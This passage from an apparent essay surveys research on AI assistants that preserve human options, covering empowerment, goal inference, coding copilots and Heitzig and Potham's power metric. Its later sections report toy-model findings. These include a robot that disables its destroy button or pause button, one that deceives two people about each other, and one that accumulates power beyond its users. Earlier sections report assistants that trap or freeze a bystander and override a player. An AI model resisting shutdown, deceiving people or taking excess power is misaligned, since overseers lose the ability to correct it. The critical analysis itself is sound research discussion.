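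The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials with random goals, and the average number of steps in the successful trials. Four blocks surrounded the person in the centre, while two were enough in the corner.

| Assistant | Person in the centre | Person in a corner |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the right one | 100% (2.57 steps) | 100% (4.35 steps) |
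| Goal inference, two candidates without the right one | 55% (3.3 steps) | 92% (4.51 steps) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% (2.27 steps) | 90% (4.35 steps) |
| Empowerment | 100% (4.8 steps) | 100% (5.24 steps) |
| Cheap stand-in | 100% (6.71 steps) | 99% (8.79 steps) |

Goal inference is clearly better than empowerment if the robot has a short list of goals that includes the right one. It never fails, and from the centre it needs only about half as many steps. If the list is wrong or very long, goal inference fails about half the time from the centre. Its average of 2.27 steps makes it look faster than it is, because that average excludes the trials in which the person never arrived.

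The failures happen when the robot guesses wrong and puts a block on the real goal. The person walks up to the block and waits, which gives the robot no new information, so neither of them moves again. Du and colleagues note that switching to empowerment then would free the goal, and they suggest combining it with goal inference. A real person would probably point at the block or shout, so the test may exaggerate how often goal inference fails. But it does show how much goal inference depends on the person being able to correct a wrong guess.

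### A lander that stays in the air

Du and colleagues tested real people on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land between two flags. A copilot program could change the player's commands. It had access to the lander's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 commands, but not the location of the flags. Twenty people played 50 games with each of two copilots, in varying order and without being told how the copilots differed. One copilot learned only from the game's results, so it had to infer implicitly where the player was heading. The other also got a bonus for the spread of ten simulated outcomes.

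People landed successfully in 33% of games with the empowerment bonus and in 17% without it. With the bonus, they also agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier. They rated control over the lander higher too, at 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, but this difference was not significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. Judging by the players' comments, this may be because the copilot slowed and steadied the lander but left them less control over the side thrusters. Players lost some control over individual movements and gained some over where the lander came down, and a designer has to decide which kind of control to count as the person's options.

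The copilot had some information about what people wanted, because it was rewarded during training for landing at the right place. The weight on empowerment therefore mattered a great deal. In trials with simulated pilots, Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results at 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which prevented landing.

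Suppose a landing earns 100 points and ends the game, while a hovering lander has an empowerment of 10 at each of 1,000 steps. Its empowerment is high because, unlike a landed one, it can still go almost anywhere. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, hovering earns 10,000*c* points, where *c* is the weight on empowerment. When *c* is above 0.01, the copilot scores higher by never landing.

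The player wanted those possibilities only in order to land. People often have to give up options to use one of them, as Marcus and Davis pointed out with the example of an ape and a grape. An assistant that gives too much weight to open options will therefore get in the way just as the person makes up their mind, and so will anyone who applies von Foerster's "always" to each act separately. Lowering the weight solves this only if somebody also includes the value of finishing in the reward.

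### Opening a door or guarding a dead end

Turner and colleagues had shown that most goals reward keeping options open. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, used this result as a reason to help. If options are useful for most goals, an agent that doesn't know another's goal will usually help by giving it more of them. Their helper watches a "leader" and tries to increase one of three measures of the leader's choice:

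- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader can reach within *n* steps.
- Entropic choice is the uncertainty, in bits, about where the leader will be after *n* steps if it behaves as usual.
- Immediate choice is the uncertainty about the leader's next action.

Suppose the leader is at a crossroads with four roads, and takes one of them 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Its discrete choice is four, or 2 bits. Its entropic choice over one step is about 1.36 bits, because the rarely used roads count for less. Franzmeyer and colleagues hold the helper's actions fixed when calculating entropic choice, because otherwise the helper could raise the score by moving around more.

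In one test, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. With a long horizon and enough weight on later steps, the helper learned to stand there. In another test, the apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor, and the leader could reach it without help. A helper with a short horizon and a high weight on later steps blocked the entrance. This kept the leader's score high, because the leader has up to five moves in the open but can only go on, go back or stay in a corridor. With a longer horizon, the helper stayed out of the way. AvE also blocked the dead end at two of the three horizons tried.

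The results in harder games were better. In one, where two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple at the same time to pick it up, the helper did about as well as one that shared the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers shielded the leader from its pursuers, and the leader was caught less often than when the helpers learned from its own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this is because captures are rare, while the measure of choice gives feedback at every step. Even when a designer knows the leader's goal, training a helper to increase the leader's options can therefore work better than training it on the goal.

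The harder games used immediate choice, which is quick to compute but is a strange measure of freedom, because a leader that knows exactly where it is going scores zero and one that is equally likely to take any of four roads scores 2 bits. Franzmeyer and colleagues kept the leader's habits fixed, so the helper could raise the score only by changing the leader's situation. An assistant that talks to people could also raise it by making them less sure of what they want.

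### Effective empowerment

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, wanted a measure that would work in more complicated surroundings. Calculating ordinary empowerment requires a search through behaviour that the person may never show. They left out the search and measured the control that people exert as they actually behave. They called this effective empowerment:

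E = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the person's action at step *t*, sₜ is the state at that step, and s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. *I* is the mutual information between the action and that later state. The sum covers all steps, with later ones weighted less by γ. Because later steps count, the assistant has a reason to help the person reach states from which they will have more control.

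Suppose all four doors in the hallway are open, but the woman only ever goes to the library or the kitchen, each half the time. Her empowerment over the four rooms is 2 bits, but her effective empowerment when she picks a door is 1 bit. Effective empowerment leaves out the broom cupboard because she never goes there, so nobody has to exclude it by hand. But if she always goes to the library, her effective empowerment at that moment is zero, and the robot gains nothing by keeping the other doors open in case she changes her mind. She may also have stopped trying a door because it used to be locked. Because effective empowerment is based on what she does, it treats a door she has given up on as one she doesn't need.

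A neural network estimates the measure by learning to distinguish states that followed a situation from states picked at random. It does this once with the person's action as an input and once without. If knowing the action makes the later state much easier to predict, the action had a large effect, and the assistant gets a higher reward.

Myers and colleagues also proved a link between this measure and what people want. Let *J* be the average reward the person obtains and β how reliably the person picks better actions over worse ones. Then, if the assistant looks far enough ahead:

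√E ≤ (β/e) × J

where e is about 2.718. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a certain average reward. The proof assumes that the person could eventually reach every state, and that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all of them. The average thus includes many goals that nobody has, and the result promises nothing about any particular goal.

In tests on the block-moving grid, effective empowerment did about as well as AvE with two blocks, though it learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks it did much better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues then tried Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, using a program that imitated human players in place of a person. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored about 91 with effective empowerment, 39 when the assistant inferred the person's reward, and 5 with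 AvE. It scored 69 with an assistant that acted at random, so acting on a poor guess about the reward was worse than acting at random. Effective empowerment also scored highest in two other kitchens, but by smaller margins.

No real people took part. Myers and colleagues also point out that an assistant that maximised a couple's empowerment might try to stop them having a child, because parents can go to fewer places on holiday. Better estimation will not remove this risk. The problem is the same as with the hovering lander, but the damage would be much worse.

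### Coding assistants that stop at decisions

Some of the same researchers then applied the idea to language models. Programmers often accept a long suggestion from a coding assistant and then have to repair the part where it assumed the wrong thing. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained assistants to write the obvious part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. The training data consist of finished programs, and nobody has to label or rate anything:

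1. Cut a program at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how likely the text after the cut is, given the text before it.
3. Take the longest stretch whose total probability is above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write that stretch and then stop.

Suppose the next four tokens (words or pieces of words) have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5. The product of the probabilities is 0.86 after three tokens and 0.43 after four. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. The model that estimates the probabilities isn't given the problem the program is meant to solve, so it should assign high probabilities only to what most programmers would write next anyway.

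Ellis and colleagues connect this rule with effective empowerment. The information that a programmer's next token carries about the finished program can't be greater than the uncertainty about the token, so writing a token that anyone could have predicted gives the programmer almost no control. But an unpredictable token doesn't always give the programmer control either. Whether to call a variable "total" or "result" may be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does. An assistant following the rule will therefore stop for some trivial choices. It may also pass over important ones, when most programmers do the same thing without thinking but this programmer had a reason not to.

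Ellis and colleagues trained the assistants on a language model's attempted solutions to 4,138 programming contest questions. In the first experiment, a language model also played the programmer, accepting or rejecting each suggestion and then adding some code of its own. With a small Llama model as the assistant, the simulated programmer solved more than twice as many problems as with the best alternative. The alternatives included assistants that always stopped after 10 or 20 tokens, so short suggestions alone do not explain the gain.

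Eighteen people then compared an assistant trained in this way with an untrained one that stopped after 20 tokens, without knowing which was which. Each worked on a contest problem for 25 minutes alone and for 15 minutes with each assistant, and 78% said they would rather use the trained one. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% for the other, and deleted less of what they had accepted. 61% also found its suggestions more relevant, but this could easily be chance.

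The empowering assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, while the other made about 333, which were nearly twice as long. People therefore accepted fewer suggestions from the empowering assistant, about 17 each against 21. They seem to have liked it partly because it interrupted less. The study also used a much lower threshold than the simulation, about 0.06 instead of 0.8, because people in a pilot study had preferred it. As a result, the assistant often wrote text that was far from certain.

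Nobody in the study used an assistant that asked what they wanted or tried to infer it. The results therefore favour stopping early over continuing to write regardless, but don't show whether stopping early is better than a good guess at what the person wants. The study also measured what people liked after a quarter of an hour. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants in practice, found a meaningful potential for disempowerment in conversations with them. It warns that optimising for short-term satisfaction may encourage behaviour that undermines people's empowerment in the long run. If so, a preference for an assistant is weak evidence that it widens anyone's options.

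### Better guesses about goals

Goal inference has improved since Du and colleagues tested it. Researchers now usually study it as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine work towards the same reward but only the person knows what it is. *AssistanceZero* (2025) used a building game based on Minecraft, in which the assistant helps build a structure that nobody has described to it. A neural network predicts the reward and the person's next actions, and the assistant uses both predictions to search through possible moves. A long list of possible goals made goal inference fail on the grid in 2020, but this method works even when the possible goals are whole buildings. However, the assistant depends on a good model of how people respond to it.

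In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the person wants one of two shapes. The robot gives each shape a probability and updates it after every move the person makes. How much the robot learns from a move depends on what the person would have done if they wanted the other shape. It learns a lot from a block placed on the side if the person would have placed it on top for the other shape, and nothing if they would have put it in the same place for either shape.

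If a robot that infers goals treats every square on the grid as equally likely to be the goal, the chance that the person can reach the goal is the share of squares within reach. A robot that plans well with these probabilities will open up as many squares as possible, as an empowering robot does. As it learns more, it will concentrate on the likely squares. In principle, goal inference with well-calibrated uncertainty therefore includes keeping options open as a special case. It loses this advantage if the right goal is missing from the list of possible goals or if the robot becomes overconfident early.

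How often a coding assistant should stop at decisions depends on how much the programmer has already told it. Someone who describes a whole program in writing has stated most of the goal, and would find it a nuisance if the assistant stopped at every decision. Stopping makes more sense when someone is typing in an editor, because they have told the assistant much less.

### What people could do, and what they would do

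Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, reject goal inference for a different reason. They argue that people's goals change and that behaviour doesn't reveal them reliably, so a robot should form no beliefs about what a person wants now. They also criticise ordinary empowerment because it doesn't measure whether people can achieve goals and ignores their limited ability to find the best action. Suppose a door in the hallway opens with a code that the woman can never remember. The room behind it still adds to her empowerment because some sequence of key presses would open the door, even though she has no practical way in.

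Their robot instead models what a person would do if they had a certain goal, estimates how likely they would be to achieve it, and repeats this for a wide range of goals. The room behind the keypad counts for almost nothing, because the woman would fail to get in even if she wanted to. A room she never visits but could easily enter counts in full, although it adds nothing to her effective empowerment. This measure is closer to what people usually mean by having an option, but it requires a model of how people would act on goals they may never have had, which is harder to check than a record of what they do. Heitzig and Potham argue from theory and stylised examples, and their working hypothesis is that such a robot would be useful as well as safe.

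*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes progress on the original, maximal kind of empowerment, which it calls potential empowerment. The agent learns a set of skills, estimates how many different ones it could carry out from each state, and heads for the states with the most. A skill can respond to what happens along the way, so this method would give credit to a traveller who reads the departures board before choosing a platform. In the survival game Crafter, the agents learned to make tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear. Ji and colleagues counted only control over the agent's possessions, because otherwise an agent might value the ability to lower its own health.

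These agents increase their own empowerment, not a person's. Ellis and colleagues had warned that an assistant trained that way would become a general power-seeker. To use the method for assistance, a designer would have to estimate which skills a person could carry out, and a machine can't practise those by trial and error as it does its own. The designer would also have to consider people other than the user, because helping one person can disempower a bystander (*When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, 2025).

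## Choosing whose options to increase, and how to add them up

The maxim is to increase the number of choices, but it does not specify whose. This hardly matters when an assistant serves one person and affects no one else. In a shared house or a hospital, one action can give options to one person and take them from another. Anyone applying the maxim there has to decide whose options to count and how to compare one person's gains with another's losses.

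### Ten cars for Lena or a bus pass for Omar

Lena now has a car and a train ticket, so she has two ways to get to work. Omar, who cleans the same office, has only a bicycle. Their employer can afford either ten more cars for Lena, each in a different colour, or a bus pass for Omar. Most people would buy the bus pass, but if each colour counts as a different option, the cars add more choice. They add ten options, while the bus pass adds one. Measured in bits, Lena would go from 1 to log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6, and Omar only from 0 to 1.

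Sweeting's general objection is that the earth is finite and unequal, so it matters whose possibilities grow, what resources this takes, and how each new possibility affects other people. Ten cars, for example, take up parking spaces and pollute the air that Omar breathes on his bicycle. The maxim is usually taken to mean that one should give others more viable alternatives. Sweeting thinks this is useful for resisting paternalism but is not the all-purpose ethical principle that von Foerster presented it as.

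Cyberneticians attribute a related saying to von Foerster, "A is better off when B is better off". It fits his view that no one person is the centre of the universe, but it is little help to the employer. As a statement of fact, it is true of two people who share a bridge but not of two who want the same parking space. As an aim, it implies that A should care about B, but not how much of A's freedom should be given up for B's. It is also about how well off people are, and having more choices does not always make them better off.

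### An assistant that blocks the hallway

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers* (later retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*), tested empowering assistants with a second person present. Their simulated world is a small grid with walls, boxes and a hallway that only one person can pass through at a time. A user starts trapped behind boxes in a corner, while a bystander starts free. Each scores a point for reaching a star. In some grids, they must pick up a key first. The task does not make them rivals, because they can stand on the star at the same time and neither's points depend on the other's.

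The assistant does not know where anyone wants to go. Yang and colleagues rewarded it only for increasing the user's options, which they measured in four ways: an estimate of empowerment, the cheap stand-in from AvE, and the discrete and entropic choice measures of Franzmeyer and colleagues. They also tried four sets of abilities:

- The assistant walks around the grid and can push or pull a box next to it.
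- It walks around but can only push boxes.
- It has no body and can move any box.
- It has no body, can move any box, and can freeze the bystander for four steps.

The bystander lost empowerment under all four measures with every set of abilities. In the first grid, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box into the hallway, which shut the bystander in. The assistant would have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it had no reward for doing so. When it could only push, it helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much. The assistant that could freeze the bystander did so more often as training went on, although it was not directly rewarded for this. People on the grid cannot walk through each other, so a bystander who stands still probably gets in the user's way less.

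To test whether this depended on where people were going, Yang and colleagues tried 110 placements of the key and the star on the first grid. The bystander lost in 106 of them. In the other four, the star was in the hallway, where the assistant could not push the box. This result is less striking than it looks, because the walls, boxes and starting positions stayed the same and the assistant could not see the goals anyway. In the revised study they generated 400 layouts, and the bystander lost in 27% to 96% of them, depending on the condition. These percentages do not estimate how often the bystander would lose in a real home, because the program that generates the layouts searches for a place to trap the user and puts boxes around it.

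They also prove that the bystander loses overall if the assistant's extra blocking harms the bystander more than the other changes in its behavior help. This is nearly true by definition, but it gives designers a reason to check whether the assistant can close a passage that others need and whether closing it raises the user's score.

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in the 106 cases where the bystander had lost empowerment. The bystander gained empowerment in 52% of them, and the assistant made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also scored more points, but the user scored significantly fewer than with an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues consider this a serious drawback because the assistant is meant to help its user, though they accept that such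 an assistant may fit society's values better. They also doubt that the method would work with many bystanders, because the assistant needs information about what each of them can do.

It is hard to say whether a household would accept this tradeoff. Yang and colleagues quote Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who uses and studies assistive robots, as saying that people will not use a device regularly unless it makes the caregiver's life a lot easier. If he is right, then when the bystander is the caregiver, the bystander's interests are partly the user's as well.

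A sum of bits has a different problem, which a grid with two people does not show. It counts every bit equally, whoever has it. Taking away one of a person's only two options lowers the sum by 1 bit, and giving a thousand more options to someone who already has a thousand raises it by the same amount. The employer who adds up bits will therefore keep buying cars for Lena.

### From single goals to everybody's power

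Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham's human power metric is the most detailed attempt to deal with this. They first set it out in August 2025, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, and tested it in a small simulation. In August 2026 they rebuilt it from axioms, with slightly different formulas. The robot in the later version works in five steps.

1. For each goal that a person might have, it estimates the chance *C* that the person would attain it if they tried. A goal already attained has *C* = 1. Otherwise *C* is its expected value one step later, multiplied by a number slightly below 1, so that delays reduce it.
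2. It combines these chances into the person's power in bits, I = log₂ Σ Cᶻ. The sum runs over all possible goals, and *z* is a number above 1 that expresses a preference for reliability.
3. It combines everybody's power at one moment into P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−aI). This sum runs over people, and *a* is a positive number that expresses aversion to inequality.
4. It does something similar over time. In the simplest version, L = −log₂ E[Σ dᵗ 2^(−mPₜ)], where E stands for the expected value, *d* gives later moments less weight and *m* expresses aversion to ups and downs.
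5. It picks actions at random, but favours those that lead to a higher *L*.

To apply the second step to the woman in the hallway, suppose she can certainly enter three of the rooms, but the fourth has a keypad whose code she gets right one time in ten. With *z* = 2 and no delays, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.01 = 3.01, which gives about 1.6 bits. Ordinary empowerment is 2 bits because it counts the fourth room in full.

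The third step adds up people's lack of power. With *a* = 1, somebody with no choice adds 1 to the sum, somebody with 1 bit adds a half, and somebody with 10 bits adds less than a thousandth, so the people with the least power dominate the sum. Suppose two people share the four rooms, and the robot can give one of them a key to all four or give each of them a key to two. The total is 2 bits either way, so a robot that adds up bits rates the two options equally. Heitzig and Potham's robot gets 1/4 + 1 = 1.25 for the single key and 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for the two keys. It chooses the option with the smaller sum, so it hands out two keys.

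The fourth step treats a bad moment much as the third treats a badly off person. Heitzig and Potham would rather have one person start with 1 bit and another with 2, and then swap, than have both start with 1 bit and end with 2. So the employer cannot easily excuse leaving Omar without a bus pass this year by promising him two next year.

In the last step, the robot chooses its action partly at random, by design. In the 2025 simulation, an action that led to one more bit of long-term power than another was 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to be chosen. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some subtle aspects of power and the robot's model of the world to contain errors, and a robot that always chose the highest-scoring action would exploit both. The randomness helps against small errors, but if a mistake makes a harmful action look ten bits better than it is, the robot will still take it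 nearly every time. Randomness also adds a risk because, as they point out in 2025, a robot that can reach a switch that destroys the world has some chance of flipping it.

### What the axioms settle and what they leave open

Heitzig and Potham list conditions that a measure of power should meet and prove which formulas meet them, much as Pattanaik and Xu did with sets of options. The table gives the main conditions.

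| Quantity | Conditions that fix its form | What the designer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attaining a goal | These fix only a general shape, and Heitzig and Potham pick the simplest case | How much delays count |
| One person's power | Treating all goals alike and ignoring unattainable ones gives a sum. Preferring reliability, and ignoring delays that affect all goals equally, gives a power *z* above 1. Requiring that unrelated situations add up gives the logarithm | *z* and the list of goals |
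| Everybody's power now | Treating all people alike and giving no weight to an all-powerful person gives a sum. Ignoring equal delays, together with either inequality aversion or a limit on trade-offs, gives 2^(−aI) | *a* and the list of people |
| Power over time and under uncertainty | The conditions allow three forms, one of which simply averages | Which form to use, and how averse to be to ups and downs and to risk |

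People would argue mostly about the right-hand column. No axiom determines whether *a* should be 0.5 or 3, and the choice can decide whether Omar gets his bus pass. In von Foerster's terms, this is an undecidable question, and whoever sets the number is responsible for it.

The list of goals has the same problem as the coloured cars. The measure treats all goals alike, so "get to work in a red car" counts for as much as "get to work by train" if both are on the list. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others and that this can distort the result. They suggest using every state in the robot's model as a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list, but then whoever builds the model decides whether it records colours.

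Treating people alike also means ignoring why they have little power. A tenant locked out by a landlord counts the same as a landlord who lost his keys if they have equally few options left. Sweeting's complaint about inequality was partly about injustices that existing rules keep in place, and a measure of present and future power does not show that they are unjust.

### How it differs from empowerment

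Both measures are in bits, and both equal log₂ *k* for someone who can reliably bring about any of *k* outcomes. They differ when people or their surroundings are unreliable. For the two faulty buttons, each of which lights the wrong lamp one time in ten, empowerment is 0.53 bits. Heitzig and Potham's measure is log₂ (0.9² + 0.9²) ≈ 0.70 bits with *z* = 2, and 0.85 bits with *z* = 1. Heitzig and Potham prove that in a one-step choice like this, their measure is at least as high as empowerment if *z* = 1, there is one goal for each outcome and the person never errs. It can be lower than empowerment if the person makes mistakes, which don't affect empowerment.

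The difference is bigger for the slide into one of sixteen random cells, which has an empowerment of zero. If the goals are the sixteen cells, Heitzig and Potham's measure with *z* = 2 is log₂ (16 × 1/256) = −4 bits, so a random outcome scores lower than a single certain one. They give the symmetry between +4 bits for full control over sixteen outcomes and −4 for none as a reason to set *z* at 2. One may doubt whether a person who lands somewhere at random has less power than a person who always lands in the same cell, since neither can affect where they land.

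In the 2025 simulation, a person stood behind a locked door that only the robot could open, and the robot treated every open square as a possible goal for the person. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, having found by itself that each step would let the person attain more goals. But there was nobody else on the grid, so the simulation did not test how the measure adds up different people's options. Heitzig and Potham also did not compare the robot with one that used ordinary empowerment, which might have learned the same behavior.

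### How many options to put on a menu

Suppose the robot can offer a person any number *k* of options, each of which attains a different goal. The person sometimes picks the wrong one. In the usual model of such mistakes, the chance of picking the right one is

eᵇ / (eᵇ + k − 1)

where *b* measures how reliably the person chooses. If *b* is zero, the person picks at random. The person's power is the logarithm of *k* times this chance to the power *z*. Every additional option adds a goal but makes all the goals harder to attain. Heitzig and Potham show that the best number is about

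(eᵇ − 1) / (z − 1)

With *b* = 2 and *z* = 2, this is (7.39 − 1) / 1 ≈ 6.4, and six options are slightly better than seven. A person with six options picks the right one 60% of the time and has 1.09 bits. With two options, the person picks the right one 88% of the time but has 0.63 bits.

The exact number of options matters little, since ten still give 1.02 bits, but the best number depends heavily on the assumptions. It is 19 if *b* is 3 instead of 2, and two if *b* is 1. A limit exists only because *z* is above 1. With *z* = 1, mistakes would make each further option less useful but never harmful, so human fallibility alone would not keep the menu short without the preference for reliability.

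The model also gives a strange result for long menus. With *b* = 2 and *z* = 2, someone who has 41 options has slightly less power than someone who has one. The model wrongly treats all options as equally easy to confuse. Someone looking for a cookbook, for example, seldom picks a dictionary by mistake. Experiments on choice overload also found no fixed limit of this kind.

### Protecting a person's last bit of choice

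The number *a* determines how much the strong may gain at the expense of the weak. Heitzig and Potham prove that if *k* is at most 2ᵃ − 1, no gain to *k* people who start with 1 bit each can make up for taking another person's only bit.

With *a* = 3, this protects one person against 2³ − 1 = 7 others. When all eight have 1 bit, each adds 2⁻³ = 1/8 to the sum, for a total of 1. If one of them loses that bit, that person alone adds 1. The other seven still add something, however much power they gain, so the sum rises above 1 and the robot counts the change as a loss.

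With the same value of *a*, the bus pass is the employer's better choice. It gives a sum of 1/8 + 1/8 = 0.25, while buying Lena the cars gives (1/12)³ + 1, or slightly above 1, and the lower sum is better. With *a* = 1 the bus pass is still better, but only narrowly, with a sum of 1 against about 1.08. With *a* = 0.5 the cars are better, with a sum of about 1.29 against 1.41.

Heitzig and Potham compare this protection to minimal individual rights, but it is weaker than a right because it depends on how many other people there are. With eight others instead of seven, the robot may take the person's last choice if each of the eight ends up with more than 2 bits. With a million others who have 1 bit each, it may do so if each gains about three millionths of a bit. To protect one person against a million, *a* would have to be about 20, and then the result would depend almost entirely on whoever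 has least. Someone who wants nobody to lose their last choice would do better to forbid it outright.

The measure usually favours sharing things equally. If each extra amount of money adds as many options as the last, or fewer, the robot splits the money equally between two people. But if something is useful only whole, the robot may give all of it to one person. If two neighbours each need a stairlift, the robot would not give them half of one each, because half a stairlift would not get either of them upstairs.

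It could also help with the conflict that Yang and colleagues found between a user and a bystander. Heitzig and Potham mention that a robot could assist one person in the ordinary way but be barred from actions likely to reduce everybody's total long-term power. This would keep the user first, but a limit on the total does not protect each person separately. Suppose the user is trapped with 0 bits and the bystander has 3. The assistant can free the user, raising them to 3 bits, by a move that leaves the bystander with 1. With *a* = 1 the sum falls from 1.125 to 0.625, and a lower sum is better, so the rule allows the move even if there is another way to free the user that harms nobody, whereas a robot that maximised the measure would look for that other way.

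### Behaviour that follows in toy models

Besides the result about menus, Heitzig and Potham prove three results about how their robot would behave in very simple situations with only one person.

The robot sometimes asks for confirmation. Suppose someone wants it to do either A or B, gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and loses 1% of the value for each step of delay. If the robot obeys the first order, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89. If it asks for confirmation once, and starts again when the answers differ, the chance rises to 0.96. Asking twice lowers it slightly, because the extra delay outweighs the mistakes it prevents. A 2025 version of the calculation had the robot asking twice, but it left out the delay in the round that finally succeeds.

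The robot also makes commitments. For example, it might offer a person two buttons, one of which makes it do A and the other B. If the robot has labelled the buttons and keeps to the labels, someone who makes no mistakes can get either result for certain and has 1 bit of power. Otherwise, the person has to guess. With *z* = 2, their power is log₂ (1/4 + 1/4) = −1 bit, which is less than the 0 bits they would have if the robot did A without asking, so the robot labels its buttons. This is one of the more attractive results, because the measure rewards a machine for being predictable without specifying what people want.

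The results about switching the robot off are more worrying. Suppose a person has 100 bits of power while the robot is working and 90 while it is paused or destroyed. A working pause button and a working destroy button each give the person 1 more bit. Heitzig and Potham find that the robot usually disables the destroy button, because the person would lose the robot's help for good. The robot leaves the pause button working only if it expects the person to press the button in fewer than about one in eleven steps.

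This robot resists in order to preserve the person's options, whereas one that follows Future State Maximization would resist to preserve its own. But the more likely people are to stop it, the less it lets them. It also relies on its own estimate of how much it helps, so a robot that greatly overrated its help would disable the pause button just when people had good reason to press it. Heitzig and Potham list the refusal among the possibly undesirable effects, though they add that it occurs only when it increases human power as they measure it. That condition would do little to reassure somebody who wants to switch the robot off because they think the measure is wrong.

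### Behaviour that they expect but have not proved in general

Heitzig and Potham describe several other effects, giving informal arguments in 2026 and worked examples in the 2025 supplement. They expect the robot to follow social norms, such as driving on the right, because people make plans assuming that others will follow these norms.

Heitzig and Potham also expect that the AI might deceive people. In their example, two people can each cooperate or refuse. If both cooperate, each has a 3/4 chance of attaining their goal. If only one does, that person has a 1/3 chance and the other is certain to succeed. If both refuse, each has a 1/6 chance. Each person therefore does better by refusing if the other will cooperate, and by cooperating if the other will refuse. When both correctly predict what the other will do, one is certain to succeed and the other has a 1/3 chance. If each wrongly expected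 the other to refuse, both would cooperate and each would have a 3/4 chance.

The robot can do better by its own measure if it convinces each person that the other will refuse. Both then cooperate to avoid the worst outcome, and each has a 3/4 chance. With *z* = 2 and *a* = 1, the sum that the robot minimises falls from 10 to about 3.6. But it does this by making each person think badly of the other, which is hard to reconcile with the view of von Foerster's friend from Marrakesh that the whole problem was trust. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot for differences between people's beliefs about each other and the truth. This would help, but it also means that the number of attainable goals was not enough on its own.

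In another of their examples, about self-harm, the robot can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. The pill gives the person one more option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. If the person can attain 100 goals and the robot gives weight to the future, it hands over the pill only if the chance that the person takes it at any step is less than about one in a million. Few people would object to withholding the pill, but the same reasoning could lead the robot to withhold a motorbike, and the robot becomes more cautious the more options the person has to lose. Sweeting valued the maxim as a defence against paternalism, but applying it to people's options over a long enough period can bring paternalism back.

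The robot may also end up with far more power than the people it serves. In one example, it opens boxes of switches, some with labels that people can read and more with labels that only the robot can read. It hands over the switches people can read and keeps the others, because passing on switches that people can't use would only take time. Everyone gains options, but the gap in power between people and the robot grows. Heitzig and Potham think it is debatable whether this is a problem. The accuracy of the robot's measure of human power would matter a great deal, because people would become less and less able to correct it.

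Heitzig and Potham also note that questions about population and about who counts as human are likely to arise in very large settings. Questions about population can arise even in a single family, because each person added to the sum, however powerful, makes the total worse. The formulas use a fixed list of people, and someone who died would stay on it with no options, so the robot has no incentive to cause a death. But if a designer let the list grow as children were born, the robot would count every birth as a loss unless the child gave other people enough power to make up for it.

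## Keeping options open when an act cannot be undone

Heitzig and Potham's robot is designed to increase people's power. A designer could aim for less and build a robot that does some other job, such as cleaning floors, without taking away anybody's options. This aim matters most for acts such as breaking a vase or draining a marsh, because nobody can reverse them if they turn out to be mistakes.

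### Fewer options than when?

Suppose the robot comes down the hallway to deliver a parcel. Two of the four doors are open, and a draught is about to slam one of them, which will lock. The robot could hold that door and unlock the other two, but it delivers the parcel and leaves. The woman in the wheelchair can now get into one room. Whether the robot has cost her any options depends on the baseline, which is the situation the designer compares the result with:

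- Compared with the situation when the robot arrived, she has lost one room.
- Compared with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, she has lost none.
- Compared with the best result the robot could have achieved, she is three rooms short.

If a designer uses the starting situation as the baseline, the robot is held responsible for changes it didn't cause, such as those made by draughts or other people. If the baseline is the best attainable result, the designer is again asking the robot for as many options as possible. Comparing with inaction comes closest to the everyday idea of doing no harm, but somebody has to decide what "doing nothing" means for a machine that is already driving a car. Von Foerster's word "increase" also needs a baseline, and he never gave one.

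### What it is worth to wait

Economists have studied irreversible decisions since at least 1974, when Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* examined developments that destroy something irreplaceable. A small example illustrates their main idea. A town can build on a valley, for a return of 60, or leave it wild. In a few years the wild valley will prove to be worth either 100 or 0, with equal chance. The town can build later, but it can never restore the valley after building.

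If the town decides now, building yields 60 and preserving the valley for good yields 50 on average, so the best it can do is 60. If it waits, there is an even chance that it will learn the valley is worth 100 and keep it, or learn the valley is worth nothing and build. Waiting therefore yields (100 + 60) / 2 = 80 on average, which is 20 more than deciding now, so the town should wait unless the delay reduces the payoff by more than 20.

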